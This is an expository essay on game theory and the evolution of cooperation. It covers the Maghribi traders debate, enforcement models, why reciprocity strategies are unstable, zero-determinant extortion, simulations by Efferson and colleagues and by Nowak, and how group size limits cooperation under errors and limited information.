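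In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) answers that he never denied the use of courts, and that the question is whether a court could make a distant agent trustworthy in advance. In the main collection of 745 documents, he counts at most six court documents that might concern disputes with agents. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the synagogue mainly kept papers in Hebrew letters, so cases before Muslim courts would be missing. Greif replies that many legal papers in Arabic script survive there too, and that 13 court cases deal with the estates of agents who died abroad, even though an agent dies only once and disputes could recur. He concedes that a court that deterred cheating would also leave few cases, so he stresses the weakness of the Jewish court, which could not compel a defendant to stand trial and awarded no damages.

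A quarrel from around 1040 suggests how legal and informal enforcement worked together. Ya'qub ibn 'Allan accused his Tunisian agent, Yahya, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After several unsuccessful appeals to the court, Ya'qub threatened to tell Jewish communities in east and west. A power of attorney then arrived in Tunisia, and people who owed Yahya money stopped paying him. Greif thinks the document belonged to this dispute, in which case a legal document prompted an informal boycott, but Edwards and Ogilvie think it concerned a different matter. Greif himself says that courts made cheating public and helped define what counted as cheating.

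Scholars still dispute how far the traders differed from Europeans, especially the Genoese, who in Greif's account relied more on courts. He found that 71 percent of the Maghribi traders acted both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21 percent in Genoa, as he would expect if a merchant's own goods served as security for his honesty. The Maghribi figure comes from private letters and the Genoese figure from notaries' records, so part of the gap may come from the sources. Greif points out in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that his critics called law the main mechanism in 2008 but said in 2012 that its relative importance could not be determined. The letters are good evidence that traders punished cheats who had not harmed them personally, but poor evidence that a network can do without courts.

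### Rules or equilibria

North would call the rule against hiring cheats the institution in this story, while Greif holds that an effective institution has to produce beliefs about what will happen to someone who cheats. The difference matters because a written rule has no effect if nobody expects anyone to act on it. Judges and police officers also choose what to do, and Binmore treats society as a single "game of life" in which officials are players like everyone else. On his account, institutions are equilibria of that game, so the repeated-game view covers them too.

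Some institutions make cooperation possible just by giving people a common signal. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast model a seller who deals repeatedly with two buyers. Suppose he gains 5 by cheating one of them, and each buyer's future custom is worth 3 to him. Only a boycott by both buyers will deter him, but if they cannot talk to each other, the second never learns that he cheated the first. A court with no power to punish solves this problem by announcing to both buyers whether the seller cheated, provided its rulings are accurate enough. The private judges at medieval trade fairs did the same for merchants.

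Other institutions add new penalties, such as prison. For a fishing village, the national courts are outside enforcement because nothing the villagers do will determine whether the police turn up, but a theorist studying the whole country has to explain the behaviour of the police too. The repeated-game view can therefore include any institution if the theorist makes the game large enough, but the game is then no longer one between neighbours who help each other. It also has many equilibria, including some in which officials take bribes. Powers and colleagues say there are essentially no models of how groups come to select among rules, as opposed to behaviour under given rules.

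### Who guards the enforcers

Daron Acemoglu and Wolitzky model a community with a single specialised enforcer. Each member chooses how much to contribute, and contributions benefit everyone, including the enforcer. He sees what each member has done and can punish anyone, at some loss to himself. If they use grim trigger, he has no reason to punish a defector, because the members will stop contributing whatever he does.

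Members contribute for fear of the enforcer, and they do better to make their contributions depend on his conduct. In one arrangement, the enforcer punishes a defector, who then contributes alone for a round before everyone else resumes. If the enforcer fails to punish, cooperation does not resume, and he loses more than he saved by not punishing. When punishment is effective enough, the members need not reduce their contributions after a defection. This is the large-scale counterpart of the arrangement in Jylachitti, where households paid their guards and watched them.

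The solution requires everyone to see everything that everyone else does, including what the enforcer does, which is more plausible in a forest village than in a state. It also requires the right expectations, since there is another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the enforcer.

Enforcement can also be unequal. In a later model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky add an elite whom the state can punish only partly, and ask how much of this protection the elite would choose to keep. Giving up some of it commits the elite to contribute more. Ordinary people then have more to lose, which encourages them to contribute more too. But the more severely the state can punish ordinary people, the less the elite gains from giving up protection, and the less equality before the law it prefers.

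## Whether reciprocity lasts once it has spread

The four views first disagree about whether reciprocity lasts once most people practise it. If it does, people who meet repeatedly can keep cooperating without inspectors and without caring about fairness. If it tends to decay, something else has to keep restoring it. Constant defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players when δ is high. This result seems to favour the repeated-game view, though it considers only one kind of newcomer at a time.

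### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

If everyone plays tit-for-tat without mistakes in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, a newcomer who always helps earns the same payoff as everyone else, because there is never a defection for her to retaliate against. Selection neither favours nor opposes her strategy, so its share of the population rises and falls by chance, a process called neutral drift. In a population of N, a single newcomer's strategy has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing tit-for-tat, or 1 percent in a population of 100. The strategy usually dies out, but more newcomers who play it keep arriving.

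A constant defector who enters this population gets 3 points from a tit-for-tat player, all in the first round. He gets 3 points in every round from an unconditional cooperator, or 15 in total. If unconditional cooperators make up a share y of the population, he earns an average of 3(1 − y) + 15y, or 3 + 12y, while nearly everyone else earns about 10. The defector therefore does better than the others once y is above 7/12, or about 58 percent.

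The defectors hurt the unconditional cooperators most, because each unconditional cooperator loses 5 points to a defector, while a tit-for-tat player loses only 1. Once the unconditional cooperators have gone, tit-for-tat recovers if it still makes up more than one eighth of the population. If drift had already made it too rare, the defectors take over.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion and describe a similar route out of constant defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among constant defectors it always defects, so it earns what they earn and can spread by drift. A third strategy, which helps in the first two rounds and then copies its partner, can invade once suspicious players exceed about 20 percent of the population. It loses 1.8 points against a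 constant defector, but it gets a suspicious player to cooperate from the second round on and earns 7 points. With these payoffs, it takes less drift to undermine constant defection than to undermine tit-for-tat.

### The instability proofs

Drift is not necessary if mutation keeps supplying a few players of a third kind. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) built their argument on this in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, illustrates it with tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-two-tats and tit-for-tat earn the same when they meet. But suppose 1 percent of the population plays suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. At δ = 0.8, a tit-for-tat player answers that defection and earns 3.9 points from the alternating retaliation that follows, while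 a tit-for-two-tats player overlooks it and earns 7. Tit-for-two-tats players therefore average about 0.03 points more than tit-for-tat players, and their strategy spreads.

The general proof covers every pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random. Such a strategy prescribes moves even for situations that never arise while everyone uses it. A second strategy can differ from it only in those situations, and one can always construct a third strategy that makes the difference profitable. In the donation game, the proof applies whenever δ is above c/b, which is also the condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Lorberbaum extended the proof in 1994 to strategies that choose at random.

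Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that the result casts doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about reciprocity, because he had relied on its stability. They had shown that no strategy passes Maynard Smith's test, but this still left many strategies that no newcomer could beat outright. García and van Veelen's *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that none of these is safe either if the game is likely enough to continue. For every equilibrium, some neutral newcomer can drift in and give a second newcomer an advantage. This holds for equilibria in which everybody defects as well as those in which everybody cooperates, so the theorem does not favour defection.

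The 1987 proof depends on players never making mistakes. Boyd himself showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can be stable if every player sometimes errs. It must then be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves, because errors make all those sequences happen. Errors can also expose a newcomer who would otherwise pass unnoticed. Suppose an unconditional cooperator in a population playing win-stay, lose-shift accidentally defects. Her partner has received no help, so he switches to defection. In the next round she helps again, and since defecting has just brought him 3 points, he keeps doing it. From that round on she loses 1 point a round, worth −5 in total. A win-stay, lose-shift player who made the same mistake would go through one round of mutual defection and then earn 2 a round, worth 8. Selection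 therefore removes unconditional cooperators from this population, but only as fast as mistakes occur. If mistakes are very rare, chance can still outweigh selection.

### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Simulations agree with the theorem. García and van Veelen represented strategies as machines with internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the current state and the partner's move together determine the next state. With no limit on the number of states, the machines could approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as desired. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, the same as in the donation game above with 1 point added to each, and δ was 0.75. In populations of 512 and 1,024 players, with one mutation in every 10,000 copies, the average payoff kept moving between high and low levels. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 percent of the departures from equilibrium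 when the population was above 500, and for up to 100 percent when it was 1,000.

Earlier simulations had produced similar histories. Brembs describes a 1993 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund that followed the same path as their 1992 simulations until generous tit-for-tat became common. Increasingly forgiving strategies then drifted in, a strategy close to grim trigger took over, and players mostly defected. Tit-for-tat again started a recovery in cooperation, but this time a close relative of win-stay, lose-shift replaced it and lasted until the simulation ended after ten million generations.

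García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies would not escape the cycles, because their theorem covers strategies of any complexity. They think the process that generates new strategies matters more. The theorem does not determine how long a population spends in each state, so it allows a society to cooperate for 99 years in every hundred or for only one.

### Four probabilities, and the limits of extortion

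To study how much time populations spend cooperating, theorists often restrict players to memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. A round has four possible outcomes, so four numbers describe such a strategy, each the probability of cooperating after one outcome. These models usually assume that the game goes on indefinitely without discounting, so the first move makes no difference in the long run and payoffs are averages per round.

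| Strategy | After both helped | After only the player helped | After only the partner helped | After neither helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a quarter | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An extortionate strategy | 5/7 | 0 | 5/7 | 0 |

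In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that some memory-one strategies force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof. The player in the last row of the table uses one. She returns help five times out of seven and never helps a partner who has just defected. If her partner helps in a fraction g of all rounds, she helps in a fraction 5g/7. He gets 3 × 5g/7 − g, which is 8g/7, and she gets 3g − 5g/7, which is 16g/7, so her payoff is always twice his. His payoff still rises with g, so if he cares only about his own earnings, he will always help. He then earns 1.14 a round and she earns 2.29, more than the 2 she would get from mutual cooperation.

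Extortion is less of a threat to cooperation than it first seemed. A player could apparently profit from holding a partner to an unfair split, but extortioners do badly in a large population because they also meet each other, and two extortioners end up in mutual defection and earn 0. The table shows what happens when extortioners share a population with generous tit-for-tat players who forgive a quarter of defections.

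| | Partner is generous | Partner is an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player | 2 | 0.62 |
| Extortioner | 1.23 | 0 |

The extortioner earns twice as much as the generous player when they meet. But whichever type the partner is, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would. If a single generous player joins 99 extortioners, she earns 0.62 on average. Each extortioner earns 1.23 from her and 0 from the other 98, for an average of about 0.01. Outscoring one's partner is an advantage only in a tiny population, where the two types mostly meet each other.

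Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved more generally that some generous strategies are robust, meaning that selection cannot favour any rival over them. They call a strategy generous if it cooperates fully with cooperators and if any departure from mutual cooperation hurts its user more than the partner. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat that forgives up to about 28 percent of defections is robust in a population of 100. Win-stay, lose-shift is not robust, and they constructed a strategy that can selectively replace it.

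They also simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players each, starting with extortion, and the populations evolved towards generosity. When mutants could use any memory-one strategy, a population spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. This shows how strongly selection favours that region, but the region is a very small part of all possible strategies, so cooperation did not necessarily prevail most of the time. The proof also assumes weak selection, and neutral drift can still displace a robust strategy.

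Extortion does better in some other settings, where extortioners don't have to play against one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) describes two separate populations that play against each other and evolve at different speeds. The slower one can come to exploit the faster. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones if the game was long enough and the people knew they were facing a machine.

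### When help comes in degrees

All these models give players two choices, to help or not to help. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), including Fehr, one of the main proponents of strong reciprocity, let players choose how much to help. In the game, one player starts with an endowment of 1 and can send any part of it to the other, who receives double. The second player then does the same with her own endowment. If both send everything, each ends up with 2, and if neither sends anything, each keeps 1. In the repeated version, they keep taking turns, with new endowments each time.

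A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule that sets each later transfer according to the partner's most recent one. If the rule is a straight line, the answers to a transfer of nothing and to a transfer of everything are enough to describe it. These are examples of the main types:

| Type | Answer to nothing | Answer to everything | What happens between two of them |
|---|---|---|---|
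| Perfect reciprocator | 0 | 1 | Transfers stay at the opening level |
| Escalator | 0.2 | 1 | Transfers rise to 1 |
| De-escalator | 0 | 0.8 | Transfers fall to 0 |
| Ambiguous reciprocator | 0.2 | 0.8 | Transfers settle at 0.5 |

The researchers varied how many numbers define a strategy. With two numbers, one sets the opening transfer and the other shifts the response line, so a player can escalate or de-escalate but not both. With three numbers, the two ends of the line can change separately, which makes ambiguous reciprocity possible. Ambiguous players give more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one. A fourth number allows curved responses.

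The simulations had 40 groups of 24 people each, and each pair within a group played together 100 times. Cooperation spread and lasted under a wide range of conditions when strategies consisted of two numbers, but with three or four numbers it often spread and never lasted. Increasing the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference. Cooperation also stayed very low when each transfer was quadrupled instead of doubled. Cutting migration almost to zero, which would keep relatives together, raised it only slightly.

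The collapse began with drift, as it does in the two-choice game. Once nearly everyone opened with a full transfer and escalated, transfers had no room to rise, so it hardly mattered how strongly a player escalated. Responses to low transfers could therefore drift, and some responses are much easier to exploit than others. If an ambiguous reciprocator from the table meets an escalator that responds to a transfer of zero with 0.2, the ambiguous player earns about 1.77 per interaction after many exchanges, less than the 2 that each of two escalators earns when they meet. Against a more lenient escalator that responds with 0.8, the ambiguous player earns 2.14. Lenient escalators earn as much as strict ones while everyone cooperates, but they allow ambiguous strategies to invade.

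Ambiguous reciprocators did not last either. De-escalators displaced them, and transfers started low and then fell, as they did when each pair met only once. The researchers therefore expect few real people to be ambiguous reciprocators. But they think it would be arbitrary to exclude such strategies from a model, because changing one end of a response line is enough to produce one.

According to the mismatch hypothesis, people are kind to strangers because their ancestors mostly dealt with familiar partners. Efferson and colleagues conclude that if repetition alone does not sustain cooperation even between familiar partners, it cannot have produced a psychology that extends cooperation to strangers.

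### Competition between groups, alone and combined with repetition

The researchers also tested the rival explanation, that groups of cooperators displaced groups of selfish people. The 40 groups formed pairs, and each person played one game with a fellow member and one with an outsider, using a separate strategy for each. The paired groups then sometimes competed, and the winner replaced the loser. On its own, this mechanism led to cooperation within groups only if three conditions held together. First, only 8 of a group's 24 members could migrate in each generation, as opposed to 16. Second, the outcome of a contest had to depend on the difference in resources as strongly as the model allowed. Third, people had to migrate before they played, because those who moved afterwards took the gains from cooperation with them, just before their group needed those gains to win.

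Another obstacle arises when groups stay put, because a cooperative group that wins a contest replaces its neighbour with a group much like itself. If the two then compete, cooperation gives neither an advantage.

Combining repetition with competition between groups produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. This happened in many, but not all, settings where neither worked alone, including some with high migration and groups that never moved. People opened with large transfers and escalated within their groups, but opened low and de-escalated with outsiders. The groups did not have to be very different, since only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies lay between them. Repetition created a cooperative equilibrium that was easily upset, and competition between groups kept restoring it. Group competition therefore selected among equilibria, as Henrich had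 proposed, but in this model it could only select an equilibrium that repetition provided.

Mistakes weakened the 1987 proof and might be a problem here too, so the researchers repeated the whole study with players whose transfers varied randomly around the intended amount. The results for three- and four-number strategies hardly changed. With two-number strategies, mistakes slowed the spread of cooperation so much that repetition alone now failed for them too.

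### An experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then had people play a one-shot version of the same game in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, where state institutions have little influence. The players belonged to two horticultural groups, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who lived about 30 kilometres apart and had no memory of hostilities between them. Each player received 5 kina, about half a high daily wage for casual labour. The first mover could send any whole number of kina, which the experimenter doubled. Before learning the amount, the second mover stated how much she would return for each of the six possible transfers. The only thing players knew about their partner was which group the partner came from.

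Of the 73 people who moved first, 36 had a partner from their own group, and the odds that these 36 made a larger transfer were about six times those of people paired with an outsider. The 70 people who moved second tended to return more when they received more, and their odds of returning a larger amount were nearly five times as high if the partner was from their own group. They typically returned more than they had received to partners from their own group and less than they had received to outsiders. Only the combined model reliably produced this pattern.

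The experiment is weaker evidence against the repeated-game view than this suggests. The mismatch hypothesis also predicts that people will treat a fellow member like a long-term partner and an outsider like someone they will not meet again. The evidence against that hypothesis is the simulated collapse of cooperation among regular partners. If reciprocity does last in small groups, we would expect much the same behaviour from repetition alone. The participants might also have been following a local custom about outsiders, and a single experiment in two communities cannot show how such a custom arose.

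### Large populations with many new strategies

Martin Nowak reached nearly the opposite result in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, which he released in August 2026. His players choose between two actions, using strategies that depend on the last round or the last two and therefore consist of 4 or 16 probabilities. They play a couple of games with random partners. Then each player either adopts a new random strategy or considers copying another player, and is more likely to do so the more that player has earned.

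Nowak varied the payoffs to cover four kinds of game: the prisoner's dilemma; the stag hunt, where each player does best to do what the partner does; the snowdrift game, where each does best to do the opposite; and games in which cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does. With 100 players and one new strategy in every 10,000 updates, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and one new strategy in every 100 updates, payoffs reached the maximum in all of them. Strategies that remembered two rounds reached the maximum in all four kinds of game. Strategies that remembered one round often fell short in the snowdrift game, where pairs can do best by taking turns, because one player kept helping while the other kept accepting.

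Population size made the most difference in the donation game, which is the hardest test. When the benefit was 5 percent larger than the cost, players who remembered two rounds cooperated in 54 percent of moves in a population of 100, 97 percent in a population of 1,000 and 99 percent in a population of 10,000. When the benefit was 1 percent larger than the cost, cooperation failed altogether in one series of runs until the population reached about 2,500.

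These populations still lost cooperation through drift, as reciprocators became too lenient. But in a large population, frequent mutation slowed the drift by keeping many strategies in circulation. In the tit-for-tat example, if new strategies keep 2 percent of the population defecting, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 point to each defector she meets and an unconditional cooperator loses 5, so tit-for-tat earns 0.08 points more on average. That advantage is enough for selection to hold unconditional cooperation down in a large population, but chance easily outweighs it in a small one.

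Mutation also shortened the periods of defection. In a population of 1,000 with a benefit 5 percent above the cost, they lasted about 80,000 generations when new strategies were very rare and a few hundred when one update in 200 introduced a new strategy. Nowak's result is compatible with the instability proofs because cooperation still breaks down eventually, although it lasts much longer than defection.

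The result depends on several modelling choices. Nowak's new strategies often have probabilities close to 0 or 1, and when he drew them evenly from the whole range, many games no longer reached the maximum. He notes two earlier studies in which new strategies resembled existing ones and cooperation became less common. Very strong selection also trapped populations in defection. Most of his simulations assume games go on forever, but he got essentially the same results when they lasted 1,000 rounds on average.

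### What separates the two results

| | Efferson and colleagues | Nowak |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in each round | Any part of an endowment | Help or not |
| Strategy | Opening transfer and a response to the partner's last transfer | Four or sixteen probabilities |
| Population | 960 people in 40 groups of 24 | 100 to 100,000, mixing freely |
| Mistakes | None, then frequent ones of varying size | About 1 move in 10,000 at the least |

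The two models have similar total populations (960 and 1,000), but Efferson's players compete for offspring inside groups of 24, where drift is stronger than in one large population. They can also choose how much to help, which allows strategies that are impossible in the two-choice game. The models differ in how new strategies arise too, and the published results cannot show which of these differences is decisive. Running Nowak's process with continuous transfers, and Efferson's with much larger groups and more frequent mutation, would answer that fairly directly.

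Memory does not seem to be the explanation. Efferson and colleagues cite several studies of the two-choice game in which longer memory undermined lasting cooperation, but Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, found that it helped when people played only with their neighbours in a network. In a network where one-shot cooperation would need a benefit 10 times the cost to prevail, repetition lowered the ratio to 3.4 for players who considered only their partner's last move. For those who also considered their own, it fell to 1.9. Errors were a greater problem, because any rate of error removed the advantage of repetition for players who followed a fixed rule based only on the partner's last move. Sun, Su and Wang's model assumes that new strategies are very rare and selection is weak, so it does not cover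 Nowak's conditions or Efferson's.

Which model is closer to human history depends partly on whether people can vary how much they help. Efferson and colleagues point out that people can share more or less food and spend more or less time looking after each other's children. This is a good reason to prefer models with continuous choices, though some favours, such as keeping a secret, are all or nothing.

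The size of the population and how often new strategies appear are harder to judge, because they depend on what is evolving. If strategies are genetic, one completely new strategy per hundred births seems far too many. The cycles would also be so slow that a population would probably still be in whatever state it started in. At 25 years to a generation, 80,000 generations is two million years, several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. If people learn their strategies from each other, a "generation" might be a season, the relevant population would be everyone whose behaviour they can observe, and trying something new one time in a hundred would be unremarkable. Experimenters could measure how often people abandon a strategy for an untried one, and whether they make small adjustments or switch to an extreme. Fieldworkers could study communities whose members deal with each other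 constantly but rarely compete with their neighbours, and compare them with other communities. Nowak's model implies that they should cooperate about as much as the others, whereas in Efferson's their cooperation should tend to break down.

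## Whether repetition sustains cooperation in large groups

Nowak's simulated populations had up to 100,000 members, who always played in pairs. Maintaining a canal or paying for a school involves many people at once. In a group version of the donation game, each of n members can give up 1 to create a benefit of 3, which the other members share equally. If everyone contributes, each member earns 2 per round however large the group is. A member who does not contribute while everyone else does earns 3.

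The payoffs are the same as in a pair, so if everyone uses grim trigger and stops contributing for good once anybody fails to contribute, δ must again be at least one third to sustain cooperation. Wolitzky notes that the required δ does not depend on group size if members see everything that everyone does. Hume's example of the meadow implies that size matters a great deal, and game theorists come much closer to his view when they assume that people make mistakes and know only part of what others have done.

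### How errors multiply

Withdrawing contributions to punish a defector also hurts the members who did contribute, and in a large group someone will often appear to defect. Bowles and Gintis suppose that each member who means to contribute fails to do so by accident 5 percent of the time. If all n members mean to contribute, the chance that at least one appears to defect in a given round is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for a pair and 64 percent for a group of twenty. Under grim trigger, an accident would end cooperation after about ten rounds on average in the pair, and after fewer than two in the group.

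The milder threat of a one-round pause avoids a permanent breakdown, but accidents weaken it too. A member who considers defecting knows that somebody else may well slip and cause the pause anyway. In a group of twenty, the other nineteen all avoid slipping only 38 percent of the time, and his choice affects whether there is a pause only in those cases. At δ = 0.8, he gains 1 point by defecting and loses about 0.4 points in later rounds. With these numbers, a one-round pause deters defection in groups of up to five but not in larger ones.

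Longer pauses would deter more people, but the group would spend more time punishing. Bowles and Gintis report a simulation of a public goods game in which the benefit was twice the cost, δ was 0.96 and members made errors 4 percent of the time. Fewer than half of the members contributed in groups of four, and fewer than a fifth in groups of six. At that error rate, somebody makes an error in 15 percent of rounds in a group of four and 22 percent in a group of six, so cooperation broke down even though most rounds were free of errors. Bowles and Gintis expect worse results if members also receive different information about who defected. A patient enough group could still do well in theory, but they doubt that this matters much in practice, because for any fixed δ the efficiency of cooperation falls exponentially as the group grows.

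### Why reciprocity has trouble spreading

Cooperation also has to get started. In 1988 Boyd and Richerson modelled a population whose members form groups at random and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the whole group. Some members always defect, and others contribute in the first round and then continue only if enough of the group contributed in the previous round. They concluded that reciprocity is likely to evolve only in quite small groups.

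Suppose that in the example game reciprocators keep contributing only if everybody else contributed, that nobody makes mistakes, and that δ is 0.8. A reciprocator earns 1 point less than a defector in the first round. She recovers this loss only if all her n − 1 companions are also reciprocators, in which case the later rounds are worth 8 points to her. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population, this happens with probability xⁿ⁻¹, so reciprocity spreads when 8xⁿ⁻¹ is greater than 1. The second column of the table gives the share this requires. The third column covers reciprocators who are very rare but tend to meet each other, and gives the minimum probability that each companion is a reciprocator for reciprocity to spread.

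| Group size | Share of the population needed | Chance needed per companion if reciprocators are rare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 28% |
| 6 | 66% | 32% |
| 10 | 79% | 33% |
| 20 | 90% | 33% |

If each other group member has a one-in-three chance of also being a contributor, contributing is advantageous even in a one-shot game, by Hamilton's rule for relatives. So in groups of ten or more, repetition hardly helps a rare reciprocator.

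Boyd later decided that this calculation was too pessimistic. In *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016), he and the mathematician Roberto Schonmann point out that earlier models, including his own, treated each companion's strategy as an independent draw. In real populations relatives stay near each other, so cooperators cluster together. If two members of a group have inherited the same strategy from a common ancestor, a third member is more likely to have it as well. For the same average relatedness, there are therefore more groups with many cooperators and more with none.

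In Schonmann and Boyd's model of large groups, a rare cooperator has a chance of (1 − θ)^(1/R − 1) of landing in a group where at least a fraction θ cooperates, where R is the average relatedness. If R is 10 percent and cooperators continue as long as a fifth of the group does, the chance is 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent. If each other member instead had an independent 10 percent chance of being a cooperator, it would be less than 1 percent in a group of 100. If cooperators insist on nine tenths of the group, the chance in the model falls to one in a billion. Schonmann and Boyd conclude that modest relatedness can start cooperation based on lenient strategies, but that strict strategies need high relatedness.

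Leniency creates problems of its own. If cooperation can continue with only a fifth of the group contributing, that fifth must get back more than it contributes, which requires a benefit more than five times the cost. And in a group of twenty where everyone contributes, any one member can stop without consequences, because the others will continue as long as four people contribute. Boyd (2014) also cautions that even low levels of relatedness should have started reciprocity between pairs in many group-living animals, yet it is very rare among them.

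Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, object to another assumption, that players respond in an all-or-nothing way. In their model, players continuously adjust their contributions to the average of what the others gave. Takezawa reports that this change significantly alters the results and calls the 1988 argument premature. But if everybody else in the example game starts by contributing fully and then matches the average, a member who never contributes lowers the others' contributions only slowly and gains in the meantime. He does better than a contributor in groups of more than nine at δ = 0.8, and in groups of more than nineteen at δ = 0.9. In general, n − 1 must not exceed 2δ/(1 − δ) to prevent this, so doubling the group size requires players who are roughly twice as patient.

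### How much a group has to know

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) give a much more general version of this relationship between patience and size in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*. They ask how much group members must learn about one another for repetition to sustain cooperation.

The analysis begins with a group that plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma and sees one public signal after each round. The signal is "no" if everyone cooperated and "yes" if anybody defected. It does not identify the defector, but as long as nobody makes mistakes, any defection always produces a "yes". Each member therefore faces the same choice as in a pair, and this signal can support cooperation in a group of any size.

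If each member of a group of 100 defects by accident in 5 percent of rounds, independently of the others, then any one member's 99 partners all cooperate in only 0.6 percent of rounds. In the remaining rounds the signal is "yes" whatever that member does, so it gives him almost no reason to cooperate. More elaborate signals help, but for a given δ, the information the group needs in each round grows in proportion to its size.

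Sugaya and Wolitzky measure this amount by the signal's channel capacity, C, which is the most the signal can reduce an observer's uncertainty about what the members did, whatever pattern of behaviour they follow. A yes-or-no signal can convey at most one bit, and a signal with eight possible values at most three. A list with one yes-or-no entry for each of 1,000 people can convey up to 1,000 bits.

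If the group has N members, the signal provides C/N bits per member in each round. Whether this is enough depends on how patient the members are, and the relevant quantity is

(1 − δ)N/C.

Let δ be the players' discount factor, and consider the ratio of (1 − δ) times the group size to the number of bits in the signal. When this ratio is very large, the average member has almost nothing to gain in the current round by acting differently in any Nash equilibrium, so in a prisoner's dilemma nearly everyone defects nearly all the time. With δ = 0.98 and a ten-bit signal, the ratio is 2 for a group of 1,000 and 2,000 for a group of a million. Earlier theorems used the square of 1 − δ, which made them much weaker for patient players. At δ = 0.99, they ruled out cooperation only when there were far more than 10,000 people per bit, whereas the new theorem requires far more than 100.

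The proof combines three facts. A member can influence the signal only to the extent that the signal contains information about him. Because accidents are independent, the information about all the members adds up to at most C, so the average member's share is at most C/N. Finally, δ limits how strongly later rewards and punishments can depend on a small influence. The result does not depend on who receives the information, so it would hold even if the signal went only to a mediator who advised each member privately.

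The theorem describes how the requirements for cooperation grow with group size, but it is a poor predictor of the size at which cooperation will fail in a particular group. In the example game with 5 percent errors, δ = 0.8 and a yes-or-no signal, the formula rules out full cooperation only above about 29,000 members, although simple strategies break down in much smaller groups. The theorem also concerns the average member. If one seller serves thousands of buyers, only the seller is tempted to cheat, and a signal about the seller alone is enough, however many buyers there are.

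Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near converse, using random audits. In each round, every member's action has a certain chance of becoming public. Members keep a running score for each person, based only on that person's own audits, and adjust how well they treat him later. This requires no fines; in a public goods game, the group can let the other members contribute less often while an offender contributes in every round. Cooperation is possible if (1 − δ)N·log N/C is small enough. The extra factor log N, which is only about 7 for a group of 1,000, appears because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose luck in the audits is so unusual that his score becomes useless as an incentive.

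Suppose a group of 1,000 audits 20 members in each round and permanently excludes anyone it catches. Ignoring accidents, a defector gains 1 point and has a 2 percent chance of losing 2 points in every later round, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.96. If a million people audited 20 members a round, the minimum would be 0.99996. If they audited 20,000, it would be 0.96 again.

### Why collective punishment fails

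Random audits work because they let the group treat offenders differently from everybody else. Grim trigger, the one-round pause and the strategies in Boyd and Richerson's model instead raise or lower everyone's future payoffs together. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under such strategies, 1/(1 − δ) must grow almost exponentially with group size to sustain cooperation. The theorem also covers groups split into two factions, where whatever helps one faction hurts the other.

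A group that punishes collectively must decide how many apparent defections to tolerate. If it tolerates very few, errors keep triggering punishment, which uses up the gains from cooperation. If it tolerates many, it rarely punishes by mistake, but one person's defection rarely changes whether the group punishes. The table gives the best compromise for the example game with 5 percent errors, assuming the group never cooperates again after it punishes.

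| Group size | Apparent defections in one round that end cooperation | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 0.99997 |

In the group of 1,000, about 50 members slip in an average round, and the number is nearly always between 30 and 70, so the threshold for ending cooperation has to be above that range. A single defection then ends cooperation only if exactly 74 other people slip in the same round, which happens about twice in 10,000 rounds. This probability shrinks exponentially as the group grows, so the punishment has to grow exponentially. But the punishment cannot exceed the loss of all future gains from cooperation, which are worth about 2/(1 − δ) to each member. Members of a group of 1,000 would therefore have to care about what happens tens of thousands of rounds ahead, or roughly a century ahead if they deal with each other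 daily. If they could instead exclude offenders one at a time, a δ of 0.35 would be enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size.

Collective punishment would still fail in large groups if everybody could see exactly who defected, because even the best such scheme needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether the group should be punished. Sugaya and Wolitzky treat the result as a formal version of Hume's argument about the meadow, that two neighbours can rely on the threat of "the abandoning of the whole project" but a thousand people cannot.

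### Groups that meet the conditions

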